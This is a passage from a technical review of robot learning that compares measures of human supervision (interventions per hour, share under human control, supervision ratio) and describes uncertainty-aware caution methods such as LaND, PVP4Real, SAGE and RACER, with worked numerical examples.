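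If that person had visited only once an hour, and flips happened at random, the car would have driven for about 26 minutes of each hour on average and spent the rest on its roof. Collecting four hours of data would then have taken more than nine hours.

Short runs can also understate the need for supervision. At the same flip rate, a 20-minute run has about an even chance of ending without a flip. Researchers could then report no interventions, even though the robot might need a rescue in the first minute of the next run.

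### Three measures and what they hide

Three simple ratios describe different parts of the human work:

interventions per hour = number of interventions ÷ robot hours

share under human control = hours of human control ÷ robot hours

supervision ratio = hours of human attendance ÷ robot hours

With one-minute rescues and one person attending, the hallway car needs 2 interventions per hour, rescues take up about 3 percent of the time, and the supervision ratio is 1. All three figures are correct, but each would give someone planning the experiment a very different idea of the staff needed.

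The number of interventions per hour doesn't measure how long each one lasts or how serious the problem was. It also leaves out failures where nobody intervenes. For example, in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021) tested a four-legged robot on 3.2 kilometers of sidewalk under constant human supervision. The robot had minor collisions with a trash bin and a narrow pole, but nobody intervened.

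The share of time under human control does not show how often the person has to act. One six-minute takeover and 72 five-second takeovers each take up 10 percent of an hour, but the second pattern leaves the person no time for anything else. *I3L* (2026), on robots that move around and handle objects, defines separate measures for the number of takeovers, their duration and their share of the time.

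In tests of finished navigation systems on real sidewalks, how much supervision a system seems to need depends heavily on the measure used. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on about 2.8 kilometers of routes. The robot needed 256 interventions per 100 meters when steered by Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and 48 when steered by the navigation model CityWalker. Yet the share of time under human control was similar, at 16.9 percent with Gemini and 14.6 percent with CityWalker. If the robot kept a steady speed, each intervention in the Gemini test covered only about 7 centimeters of driving. These must have been very brief corrections, so comparing their number with a count of physical rescues would be misleading.

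The supervision ratio includes time spent waiting but doesn't measure how demanding that waiting is. Someone working at a desk in the same room counts the same as someone following the robot with a thumb on the switch. Papers rarely report this ratio, but readers can often estimate it from the description of the experiment.

### LaND's use of disengagements

A takeover interrupts the robot's practice, but it can also provide a training label. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a wheeled robot learned to follow sidewalks by predicting when the person monitoring it would disengage it, meaning switch off its autonomy and take control. Developers of autonomous vehicles already record disengagements during testing and use the distance between them to measure progress. When a safety monitor is already present, collecting these labels requires no extra work.

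The robot drove itself while a person followed with a remote control. When the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to, the person switched off its autonomy, steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched the autonomy back on. Every half meter, the software stored the camera image, the steering command and whether the autonomy was on.

The neural network works much like the hallway car's, but for each step of a steering plan it predicts the probability of a disengagement instead of a collision. There is only about one disengagement for every 18 data points, so a network could be right most of the time by always predicting that the autonomy would stay on. To prevent this, half of the sequences in each training batch end in a disengagement.

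Kahn and colleagues also had to handle plans that a disengagement cuts short. If the person takes over at step three of an eight-step plan, there is no record of where the last five steps would have led. The software fills in those steps with random steering commands and labels them all as disengaged, so the network learns that no later action can undo a disengagement.

To drive, the software searches for the plan with the lowest cost

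cost = Σ d̂ + α Σ (a − g)²

where the sums run over the steps of the plan, d̂ is the predicted probability of a disengagement, a is the steering command, g is the direction of the goal, and α sets how much the goal matters. The test sidewalks had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero. The software then chose the plan least likely to make the person step in, carried out its first command and planned again. Nobody had to write a reward for staying on the sidewalk, because the disengagements already defined the task.

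The dataset covers 17.4 kilometers of driving over six hours and contains 1,926 disengagements, an average of one every 9 meters, or every 11 seconds. This is a heavy workload for the monitor, although the rate is partly due to weaker policies that also gathered data for the study.

Kahn and colleagues then tested three methods on 2.3 kilometers of new sidewalk:

| Method, all trained on the same data | Average distance before a disengagement |
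| --- | --- |
| Kendall and colleagues' reinforcement learning method for cars | 2.0 m |
| Imitation of recorded actions | 13.4 m |
| LaND | 87.5 m |

A third of LaND's runs were longer than 50 meters, a distance that neither of the other methods ever reached.

The comparison is probably biased towards LaND. Imitation learning usually copies a skilled driver, but much of the data here came from imperfect policies driving between disengagements. Kendall and colleagues hadn't released their code, so the researchers rebuilt their method, and the rebuilt version learned from a fixed dataset instead of its own practice. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that disengagements are useful labels.

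LaND also improved with further practice. Kahn and colleagues ran it on another 1.3 kilometers of sidewalk, retrained it with the new data and tested it on the same stretch. The average distance before a disengagement rose from 101 to 218 meters, which means about 6 disengagements on that stretch instead of 13. With so few disengagements, chance could explain part of the improvement.

LaND reduced the number of takeovers, but the monitor still had to follow the robot the whole time. At the robot's average speed in the original data, 87.5 meters between disengagements means about 33 disengagements per hour, and 218 meters means about 13.

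### What disengagement labels cover

Disengagement labels can cover mistakes that a robot's own sensors would miss. For example, rolling off the sidewalk into the street causes no impact and doesn't stop the wheels. BADGR's labels could even lead a robot to prefer the street, because they favor smooth ground. A person watching the robot knows the street is dangerous and can label the mistake before a car arrives.

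However, the label doesn't show how serious the mistake was. Turning into an empty driveway and rolling in front of a truck each count as one disengagement, so LaND's planner treats them as equally undesirable. To distinguish them, developers would have to record the reason for each takeover.

Many disengagement labels also depend on the monitor's judgment that something bad was about to happen, whereas collision labels come from sensor measurements. *MILE* (2025) models people as taking over when they predict that the robot will fail. A nervous monitor will take over earlier than a relaxed one, so the robot will learn to keep a wider distance.

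A small experiment gives reason not to treat every human correction as right. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. All eight knew how to operate robots remotely, and they tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. The researchers estimated that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. Steering a robot away from a wall may be easier to get right than these tasks.

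In LaND, the monitor's judgment affected the test as well as the training. If the monitor tended to disengage the robot near hedges, for example, the robot would learn to avoid hedges and would score better as a result. The test would then partly measure how well the robot had learned the monitor's habits.

### Learning from corrections on real robots

LaND learns when people take over but doesn't try to copy what they do next. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, present a method called PVP4Real that uses both kinds of information. It trains a network to estimate a value Q for each action, without any reward, by moving Q toward these targets:

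the person's action during a takeover: +1

the robot's action that the person overrode: −1

any action: γ × the highest Q available in the next state

The last rule is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward set to zero and a discount γ for delay. It spreads values from the takeovers to the steps where nobody intervened. The policy learns to choose actions with high values and, through a separate term, to copy the person's corrections.

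Peng and colleagues trained a four-wheeled delivery robot to drive along a corridor, 20 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, that contained obstacles and walking people. The robot started with no prior training and took 2,000 steps at five per second, or about seven minutes of driving. A policy that imitated human driving had about the same number of steps to learn from. Each policy then had 20 trials at each of four tasks:

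| Task | Imitation | PVP4Real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid a fixed obstacle | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears | 60% | 100% |

This is very fast learning for a robot that steers from camera and depth images. But the finished policy still collided or got stuck in three of its 20 trials with fixed obstacles and in two of its trials with a walking person. All of this took place in one kind of corridor, so the policy might do much worse elsewhere.

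The session took up to 15 minutes because the hardware and the training added delays. If one person attended throughout, the supervision ratio was about 2, twice that of the hallway car. A small laboratory may care more about the short total time than about the ratio.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used a similar method, H-DSAC, with an unmanned ground vehicle on Tianjin University campus roads shared with pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The vehicle drove continuously while a human driver stood ready to override it with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. H-DSAC uses the same targets of +1 and −1 but estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number.

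Li and colleagues trained the vehicle for 100,000 steps. They describe this as about two hours, although it would take 2.8 hours at the stated ten steps per second. Human takeovers were frequent during the first 10,000 steps and then became less common. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the training route without help. It later handled a second route it hadn't trained on.

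Li and colleagues plot the takeover rate over the vehicle's real training, while Peng and colleagues give no intervention rate for theirs. Neither paper's main text gives a collision count for the real training runs, so readers can't tell how many crashes the monitors failed to prevent. Li and colleagues do report both the amount of human control and the safety cost for a driving simulator, where human drivers supervised with a steering wheel and a screen:

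| Simulated training | Total steps | Steps under human control | Safety cost, mainly collisions | Final success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft actor-critic, no person | 1,000,000 | None | 7,940 | 73% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 | 30% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 37,100 | 49 | 70% |
| PVP, the forerunner of PVP4Real | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 83% |
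| Person driving throughout | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 97% |

HG-DAgger and Intervention Weighted Regression, which both learn by imitating the person's corrections, needed more than twice as much human driving as H-DSAC and led to worse policies. HG-DAgger had a low success rate even with this much human help.

H-DSAC's safety cost was about 250 times lower than that of unsupervised soft actor-critic. Much of the difference comes from H-DSAC training for one-twentieth as many steps. Its safety cost per step was about 12 times lower, and this reduction required a person to drive 30 percent of the time and presumably to watch for the rest. Even the person who drove throughout had a safety cost of 23, so human control didn't eliminate collisions in the simulation.

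### Software that decides when to hand over control

A person monitoring the robot could do other work if the robot reliably signaled when it needed attention. In the LaND paper, Kahn and colleagues suggested reducing human effort this way, for example by having the robot request monitoring when its predictions are uncertain.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe a system called SAGE that makes such decisions automatically. A group of neural networks predicts what will happen over the next few steps. The software combines these predictions into a risk score, which the paper calls "fear":

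F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ̂ is the networks' uncertainty and β sets the balance between them. An expert takes control when F exceeds a threshold

τ = τmax − ρ(τmax − τmin)

where ρ measures how badly the networks have recently predicted the vehicle's surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls this prediction error "curiosity". The threshold falls when the error is large, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar places.

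Suppose β is 0.5, the predicted probability of a violation is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.5, which gives a risk score of 0.4. Suppose also that the threshold ranges from 0.3 in a completely unfamiliar place to 0.6 in a familiar one. With this score, the policy keeps control in the familiar place, but the expert takes over in the unfamiliar one. The expert then keeps control for a short period so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

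Hu and colleagues intend σ̂ to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data. But their formula averages the spread that each network predicts, whereas the more usual measure is how much the networks disagree. Networks trained on the same limited data can all predict a small spread and still be wrong. The prediction error in the threshold may reveal some of these cases, but only after the vehicle has entered the unfamiliar situation.

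SAGE is also designed to limit the influence of bad corrections. When the policy learns from a takeover, each expert action is weighted by exp(Q_expert − Q_robot), where Q_expert and Q_robot are the estimated values of the expert's action and the robot's. An expert action valued one point above the robot's gets a weight of about 2.7, while one valued a point below gets about 0.37, so the policy copies the second much less strongly. This works only as well as the value estimates, which may be poor in the unfamiliar situations where experts most often take over.

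In a simulated test, the researchers switched the vehicle to a new route after 1,000 episodes. Takeovers increased immediately, then declined as the vehicle adapted. The expert in this test was another trained policy, so the result shows that the system can detect a change but provides little evidence about human workload.

Hu and colleagues also tested SAGE on a real wheeled robot in four indoor courses, two of them with a moving obstacle. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, compared with 70 for HG-DAgger, 58 for a conventional planner and 47 for soft actor-critic. The paper does not report takeover counts for the robot's training or specify whether the expert in these tests was a person or software, so the amount of human time is unknown.

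Human reaction time limits how much supervision a robot can save by calling for help. SAGE's real robot drove at about 0.4 meters per second. If a person working on something else took ten seconds to respond, the robot would travel about 4 meters, more than half the length of most of the courses. The person can therefore stop watching only if software can take over immediately or the robot can safely stop and wait.

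In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), software makes most of the takeovers instead of a person. The robot arm learns tasks such as folding a towel. A network estimates how close the arm is to finishing the task, and the software takes over when this estimate stops rising for several steps. It then steers the arm toward a state that led to progress after a similar problem earlier. Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 percent, while the average success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent.

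Deng and colleagues describe this as 57 percent fewer human interventions, but they measured the share of steps, not the number of interventions or the hours of attendance. They acknowledge that people are still needed for rare or unsafe failures. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), automates both stepping in and returning control, but keeps human takeover as a backstop. The supervision ratio may therefore have changed by much less than 57 percent.

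### Outcomes that takeovers hide

When a person takes over, we can't see whether the robot would have crashed, and so whether the monitor was right. Even if the robot was about to stop by itself, the recording contains a warning label and no evidence against it. *From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges a related problem in tests of sidewalk robots. People stepped in to keep the robots safe, which made collision and success rates less informative, so the tests measured takeovers instead.

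This loss matters little for obvious hazards. Images recorded just before a takeover or an impact both show the robot approaching a wall, so pilot takeovers could substitute for collisions in the 2017 uncertainty study.

The objection is much stronger when the monitor can't tell what is dangerous. BADGR had to push into tall grass to find out which patches it could cross. If a cautious monitor had taken over every time, the recordings would have labeled all tall grass as dangerous, and more data of the same kind would have strengthened the mistake. One remedy is to let the robot continue at low speed when contact would do little harm, and save takeovers for streets, stairs and people.

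A policy can also improve on its expert if it keeps practicing. In one of SAGE's real-world tests, the expert stopped abruptly when an obstacle cut across the robot's path. After repeated practice, the policy learned to pass behind the obstacle without stopping, which training only to copy the expert would not have encouraged.

Nobody has to step in during a simulation, so researchers can observe some of the outcomes that takeovers hide. He and colleagues trained a navigation policy on recordings of human driving, then adjusted it using takeovers. On real sidewalks, the share of distance driven under human control fell from 2.0 to 1.2 percent. In simulation, with takeovers generated by a planning program, a similar adjustment raised the success rate from 42 to 55 percent and cut the collision rate from 43 to 31 percent. But the robot also left the sidewalk in 14 percent of trials, up from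 1 percent, which a count of takeovers alone might not have shown.

### Tired monitors

People who supervise robots can get tired or bored, and may then react late or miss a problem. Kahn and colleagues call constant monitoring tedious and costly. Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that fatigue, delays and cost limit how long robots can train under human supervision. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about people who operate sidewalk robots. These concerns are plausible, but none of the three papers measures how a supervisor's performance changes over time.

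Shorter training helps supervisors stay alert, which is much easier for the 15 minutes that PVP4Real needed than for the two hours or more that Li and colleagues' vehicle spent on campus roads. But harder tasks will probably take longer to learn, and a robot that keeps learning after deployment needs supervision for as long as it can still cause harm.

Making each intervention easier may also help. AURA lets the operator type an instruction or draw a path on the video image instead of steering continuously, although the operator still has to notice the problem. In a test on recorded video, where software decided when a takeover was necessary, AURA reduced the frequency of human control by 44 percent but the time under human control by only 9.9 percent.

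Fatigue also makes a falling takeover rate harder to interpret, because takeovers become rarer both when the robot improves and when the monitor stops paying attention. Li and colleagues' vehicle completed its route without help after training, which is good evidence that its driving had improved. Without such a test, researchers could check for missed problems by recording near misses automatically or by having a rested second monitor review the video.

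## Caution under uncertainty

A robot would depend less on an alert human monitor if it slowed down by itself wherever its predictions might be wrong. To do that, it needs an estimate of how reliable each prediction is.

A prediction can be unreliable for two reasons. A car that has never driven on gravel has too little data to predict how far it will slide. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more driving on gravel would reduce it. But even after hundreds of gravel corners, the car will slide a little differently each time because the stones lie differently. This remaining randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data doesn't remove.

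Stachowicz and Levine argue that epistemic uncertainty contributes more to catastrophic failures during training, when the robot often can't tell whether an action might lead to one. Caution about missing data also fades naturally as the data comes in, so the robot can speed up.

### A pessimistic collision estimate

In their 2017 uncertainty study, Kahn and colleagues trained neural networks to predict collisions from a small camera image and a planned series of commands. Each network first produces a raw score y, which can be any number. The logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

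L(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

A score of 0 becomes 50 percent, a score of −2 becomes 12 percent and a score of 2 becomes 88 percent.

The software uses a group of networks, whose scores for the same plan differ. If μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation, the ordinary estimate of the collision probability is L(μ). The risk-averse estimate is

P = L(μ + λσ)

where the designers choose λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the disagreement between networks, while a larger λ treats it as a sign of danger.

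If the mean score is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the estimated collision probability is 0.12 for λ = 0, 0.38 for λ = 1 and 0.73 for λ = 2. The image, plan and networks are the same in all three cases, so the increase comes entirely from the weight given to the networks' disagreement.

The software adds the uncertainty before it applies the logistic function, which preserves disagreement between the networks that their probabilities can hide. Suppose the mean score is −8 and the standard deviation is 4. Most of the networks then give a collision probability below 2 percent, so their probabilities are almost identical even though their scores are far apart. With λ = 2, the software adds two standard deviations to the mean score, which gives a score of 0 and a collision estimate of 50 percent.

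### How the networks come to disagree

A single network could learn to predict its own margin of error, as each of SAGE's networks does, but Kahn and colleagues considered this unsuitable because it measures only the noise in the recorded data.

They used two other techniques. The first is bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different random sample of the recordings. From 1,000 recordings, for example, the software draws 1,000 times and puts each recording back after drawing it, so some recordings appear several times in the sample and about 37 percent don't appear at all. The networks' outputs tend to be similar for situations that are common in the data, because every sample contains plenty of them, and to differ for rare ones.

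The other technique, dropout, switches off a random selection of a network's units for each prediction. Repeating the prediction with different units switched off gives a spread of scores from one network. This takes less computation than training many networks, but it tends to underestimate the uncertainty.

Kahn and colleagues combined the two. They used 50 networks in simulation but only five on the real robots, which had to make decisions quickly. They note that a small number of bootstrapped networks often gives inaccurate uncertainty estimates, so the real robots used a cruder version of the method.

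### From collision probability to speed

The planner scores each possible plan by adding a task cost to the expected cost of a collision:

cost = task cost + P × w × v²

where v is the speed and w sets how much collisions matter. Because the collision cost grows with the square of speed, like kinetic energy, the planner can reduce it either by choosing a safer direction or by slowing down.

The real quadrotor's target speed was 1.6 meters per second. Suppose its task cost is (v − 1.6)² and w is 2, and treat P as independent of speed. The total cost is then lowest at

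v = 1.6 / (1 + 2P)

With the three probabilities from the earlier example, this gives:

| λ | Estimated collision probability | Chosen speed | Kinetic energy, compared with 1.6 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.3 m/s | 65% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.9 m/s | 32% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.65 m/s | 16% |

If more data reduced the standard deviation from 1.5 to 0.3 without changing the mean, the drone with λ = 1 would speed up from 0.9 to about 1.2 meters per second, so nobody has to write a separate rule for when it should speed up.

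The formula doesn't forbid collisions. Even if P were 1, the drone would choose about 0.53 meters per second, because it still gains something by moving. It would hit the obstacle with about 11 percent of its full-speed kinetic energy.

The real planner chooses from a fixed list of plans, 190 straight paths for the quadrotor and 49 curved ones for the car.

### Tests on a drone and a car

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past a single cylinder at 0.5 meters per second. Each training run had 400 flights, and they repeated every setting five times. Without the uncertainty term, the drone learned to fly at close to the target speed but had fast collisions during training. Adding the term made the collisions slower, but large values of λ also slowed learning, and with the largest value the drone never reached the best performance.

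To test whether any penalty on speed would have made the drone safer, even one that ignored the networks' uncertainty, Kahn and colleagues replaced λσ with a constant, which raised the collision estimate everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone perform worse without making it safer. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but it then performed its task badly. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimate helped the drone slow down in the right places, although a constant between 10 and 100 might have worked better than any they tried.

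Raising the collision penalty w didn't reduce the number of crashes either when the planner ignored uncertainty. A likely reason is that the penalty is multiplied by the predicted collision probability, so raising w has the most effect where that probability is already high. If the network wrongly predicts a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall, increasing w from 2 to 200 in the example above slows the drone only from 1.6 to 1.3 meters per second. Where the predicted probability is 12 percent, the same increase brings the drone almost to a stop.

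The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle in a room. It started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and then made about 100 flights per training run. Kahn and colleagues did five runs with λ = 0 and five with λ = 2, the more cautious setting. With λ = 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but it took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was worse.

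These counts include pilot takeovers. A pilot has less time to react when a drone is flying fast, so may take over earlier and stop some flights that would have missed the obstacle. That could exaggerate the benefit of caution, although a takeover at high speed is still a sign of risky flying.

Nobody stepped in to stop the radio-controlled car, so its crash data doesn't have this problem. However, the 13 percent drop in crashes above 0.6 meters per second comes from only two runs per setting. The car's target speed was 1.2 meters per second, so a crash at the threshold has a quarter of the kinetic energy of one at full speed. The cautious car reached similar speeds by the end of training, so it didn't show the slower learning seen with the drone.

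The evidence for the method is strongest in simulation, where the tests used the most networks and the most thorough controls. The evidence is moderate for the real drone and weak for the real car.

### Averages that hide rare crashes

Kahn and colleagues predict whether the robot will collide within the next second or two. A fast off-road car can also fail by rolling over, and the effects of a bad decision may take longer to appear. RACER, Stachowicz and Levine's method for such a car, instead estimates the return, which is the discounted total of future rewards.

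Standard algorithms estimate only the average return of each action. Suppose driving slowly always gives a return of 10, while driving fast gives 12 in 95 percent of cases and 0 in the other 5 percent, when the car rolls over. Driving fast averages 11.4, so a standard algorithm chooses it despite the rollovers.

RACER's critics, the neural networks that evaluate actions, predict the whole distribution of returns by dividing the possible returns into bins and estimating a probability for each. Stachowicz and Levine chose bins because a risky action typically produces a tall peak at a high return and a small peak near zero, which a bell curve would blur together.

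The policy then learns to maximize the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen worst fraction of cases. The software adds up probabilities from the lowest bin upward until it reaches that fraction, then averages the returns of those cases. RACER uses the worst 10 percent (α = 0.9 in the paper's notation). In the example, half of the fast option's worst 10 percent are rollovers worth 0 and half are successes worth 12, so its CVaR is 6. The slow option's CVaR is 10, so RACER drives slowly.

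Designers choose how much weight rare failures get by setting the fraction. Considering only the worst possible outcome would be too strict, since almost any action has some tiny chance of disaster.

### When only one critic predicts a failure

CVaR can also account for missing data if several critics make the prediction. RACER trains its critics separately, and their predictions tend to be similar for actions that are common in the data and to differ for unfamiliar ones. RACER pools these predictions into one distribution, called a mixture, and calculates CVaR from it.

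Suppose one critic predicts a return of 10 with certainty, while another predicts a 20 percent chance of failure, with a return of 0, and an 80 percent chance of 10. Their CVaRs, the averages of the worst 10 percent of returns, are 10 and 0, which average to 5. An equal mixture of the two predictions has a 10 percent chance of 0 and a 90 percent chance of 10, so its worst 10 percent consists entirely of failures and its CVaR is 0. The mixture's mean return is still 9, so the risk of failure would have little effect on an algorithm that used only means.

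The effect is weaker in a larger group. If only one of five critics predicts the 20 percent chance of failure, the mixture has a 4 percent chance of 0. Its CVaR is 6, and its average is 9.6.

Stachowicz and Levine prove that the mixture's CVaR is never higher than the average of the critics' CVaRs. They call the difference the ensemble CVaR gap, which is 5 in the two-critic example. They also prove an upper limit on the gap, based on how far apart the critics' worst cases are. There is no matching lower limit, so critics can disagree without creating a gap. In tests on random mixtures, however, more disagreement usually meant a larger gap.

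Just before a car rolled over in simulation, only one critic clearly predicted a failure. The average return stayed high, but the CVaR dropped sharply. In another case, the policy prevented a rollover by steering downhill, in the direction the car was starting to roll, as expert off-road drivers do.

Besides using disagreement among its critics, RACER trains each critic toward a narrow distribution for actions the car has tried and a wide one for actions beyond its current limits. This deliberately makes the critics' predictions uncertain at speeds the car hasn't reached.

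### A speed limit that rises with confidence

RACER starts with a low speed limit and raises it during training. FastRLAP's limit followed a fixed schedule, but RACER's depends on the critics. At each update, the software adjusts the limit in the direction that improves CVaR, averaged over situations the car has recorded. If the critics predict with low uncertainty that slightly faster driving is safe, a higher limit improves CVaR because the car earns more reward. If the uncertainty is high, the worst 10 percent of predicted outcomes are bad and the limit stays where it is.

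The limit has to change without disrupting what the policy has already learned. If v⁻ and v⁺ are the lowest and highest allowed speeds, the software converts a requested speed a into

speed = m + h × tanh((a − m) / h)

where m is the midpoint between the limits and h is half the distance between them. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so it leaves moderate requests nearly unchanged and compresses extreme ones.

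With limits of 0 and 2 meters per second, for example, a request for 1.2 produces 1.20 and a request for 3 produces 1.96. If the upper limit rises to 4, the same requests produce 1.24 and 2.92. Raising the limit hardly changes how the car drives at low speeds, but lets it go faster than 2 meters per second.

The networks in the 2017 study take a camera image as input, so the robot can slow down in front of something unfamiliar. The policy on RACER's real car received only the car's motion and the directions to the next two checkpoints, so it couldn't recognize a new obstacle before reaching it. Its caution mainly affected the car's speed and steering.

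### RACER's results

Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with soft actor-critic (SAC), as used in FastRLAP, by training a real car on an outdoor figure-eight course. RACER had two failures, both at or below 2 meters per second, while SAC had four. RACER's final speed was 3.32 meters per second, compared with 2.92 for SAC, and its lap time was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.9.

With only six failures in total, this comparison is weak evidence about safety. If the two methods had the same failure rate and the same amount of driving, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time by chance. The paper reports that RACER reduced failures by more than half, but its figures show a reduction of exactly half.

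The simulated results are much stronger, with five repetitions of each method on flat and on bumpy ground:

| Method | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| SAC with an automatically adjusted failure penalty | 273 | 5.93 m/s | 315 | 4.24 m/s |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 m/s | 265 | 3.99 m/s |
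| CVaR with bell-curve predictions | 253 | 2.33 m/s | 445 | 3.85 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the adaptive limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

RACER had roughly a quarter as many rollovers as SAC and finished faster. The automatically adjusted penalty hardly helped, much as a heavier collision penalty hadn't helped the drone in 2017. The safety critic, a network that estimates whether an action will lead to failure and rejects dangerous ones, did somewhat better. However, it was at a disadvantage because its original designers had trained it partly on unsafe data collected earlier, which wasn't available here.

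As the last two rows show, leaving out epistemic uncertainty increased rollovers by 77 percent on flat ground and 65 percent on bumpy ground. Leaving out the adaptive limit increased them by 57 and 52 percent, mostly early in training. But even without epistemic uncertainty, RACER had fewer than half as many rollovers as SAC, so much of its advantage comes from the speed limit and from giving weight to rare bad outcomes, not just from detecting where data is missing.

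Surprisingly, the cautious car also finished faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that fitting events as extreme as rollovers uses up some of a network's capacity and distorts its estimates of ordinary driving. With fewer rollovers in the data, the critics can better estimate the value of fast driving. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

More caution isn't always better. Focusing on the worst 10 percent of cases led to fewer rollovers and faster driving than ignoring risk altogether, but when the fraction was 5 percent or less, the car drove much more slowly.

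Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled hardware test of network disagreement in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a fast radio-controlled car to reach a target behind tires. Five networks predicted how the car would move, and the policy had to keep the expected kinetic energy lost in collisions within a limit under every network's predictions. The limit allowed light contact with a tire but not a hard impact.

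The comparison version used the same algorithm and starting data but applied the budget only to the average prediction. Over 75 training episodes, repeated three times for each version, it had higher collision costs than the version that used all five networks, which stayed within the budget and still improved on its starting policy. Three repetitions is a small number, but the versions differ only in how they use disagreement between the networks.

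### Overconfidence in unfamiliar places

All of this depends on the networks' predictions differing when they are likely to be wrong, but the networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. If none of the recordings shows a glass door, for example, every network may treat one as open space. Kahn and colleagues warn that overconfident estimates could lead to catastrophic failures.

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, explain why more data of the same kind doesn't prevent overconfidence in unfamiliar scenes. Bootstrapping and similar methods measure how uncertain a network is because it has seen too few examples of a familiar kind of scene, but they don't reliably measure its uncertainty about a different kind. A network trained on vast amounts of data from city streets may still make confident, wrong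 predictions on a country road.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar images directly and slow down when one appears. Richter and Roy (2017) used this on a camera-steered robot in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. The robot drove 50 percent faster than a safe baseline policy in familiar types of surroundings, and returned to the safe behavior in new ones while it collected more training data.

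A novelty detector can make a robot too cautious, because not every unfamiliar image is dangerous. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a robot that has trained in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. The detector would make it slow down everywhere, although ceiling color has no effect on collisions.

They solve this by translating the strange image into familiar ones. A separate network compresses the image into 32 numbers and uses them to generate several new images that resemble the training data. The collision networks then make a prediction for each. For the building with black ceilings, the generated images may get the ceiling color wrong but should still show the same walls, so the predictions agree and the robot can keep its speed. An unfamiliar obstacle may produce some images with an obstacle and some without, so the predictions disagree.

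McAllister and colleagues tested this on simulated data and data from a real radio-controlled car. It improved the results of four standard prediction methods, so a robot could avoid more crashes for the same amount of time under its own control. But they offer no guarantee, because the network that compresses the images was also trained only on familiar images and could make its own mistakes.

Uncertainty estimates should also be well calibrated, so that, for example, about 20 percent of the cases given a 20 percent chance of failure do fail. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot arm learned to insert a USB plug, and an evidential method, which estimates how much evidence supports each prediction, was better calibrated than both dropout and a group of networks. As epistemic uncertainty should, its uncertainty on a separate set of 50 attempts fell each time the training data increased, from 10 to 50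 and then 100 percent of 200 recorded attempts. These results may not carry over to driving, but they suggest that the techniques in the 2017 study are no longer the best available.

### Excessive caution

A robot can also overestimate its uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the cautious drone's poor final performance. If the estimate stays too high, the drone keeps flying slowly even in places it has learned to handle.

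The paper's other explanation is that the drone found an acceptable way of flying and had no incentive to find a better one. Caution can make this worse. If a robot avoids a route because its predictions there are uncertain, it gathers no data on that route and the uncertainty remains. Slowing down is better for learning than staying away, because a slow robot still collects images and data from the occasional gentle collision. But if the planner assigns a lower penalty to a familiar detour than to a slow trip through unfamiliar space, it will choose the detour every time.

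One remedy is to use the same uncertainty estimate to encourage exploration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) extends the 2017 collision model to moving pedestrians and uses uncertainty to guide the robot out of such habits. Vignola and colleagues require each new policy to visit situations whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum, while staying within the collision budget. The requirement changes nothing if the policy that earns the most reward already meets it.

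In the 2017 study, a single parameter, λ, sets how strongly the robot reacts to uncertainty, so reducing it to make the robot explore more also makes its collisions faster. With separate requirements for exploration and collision safety, the robot can look for unfamiliar situations and still reject those that might lead to a hard impact.

### A safe way to begin

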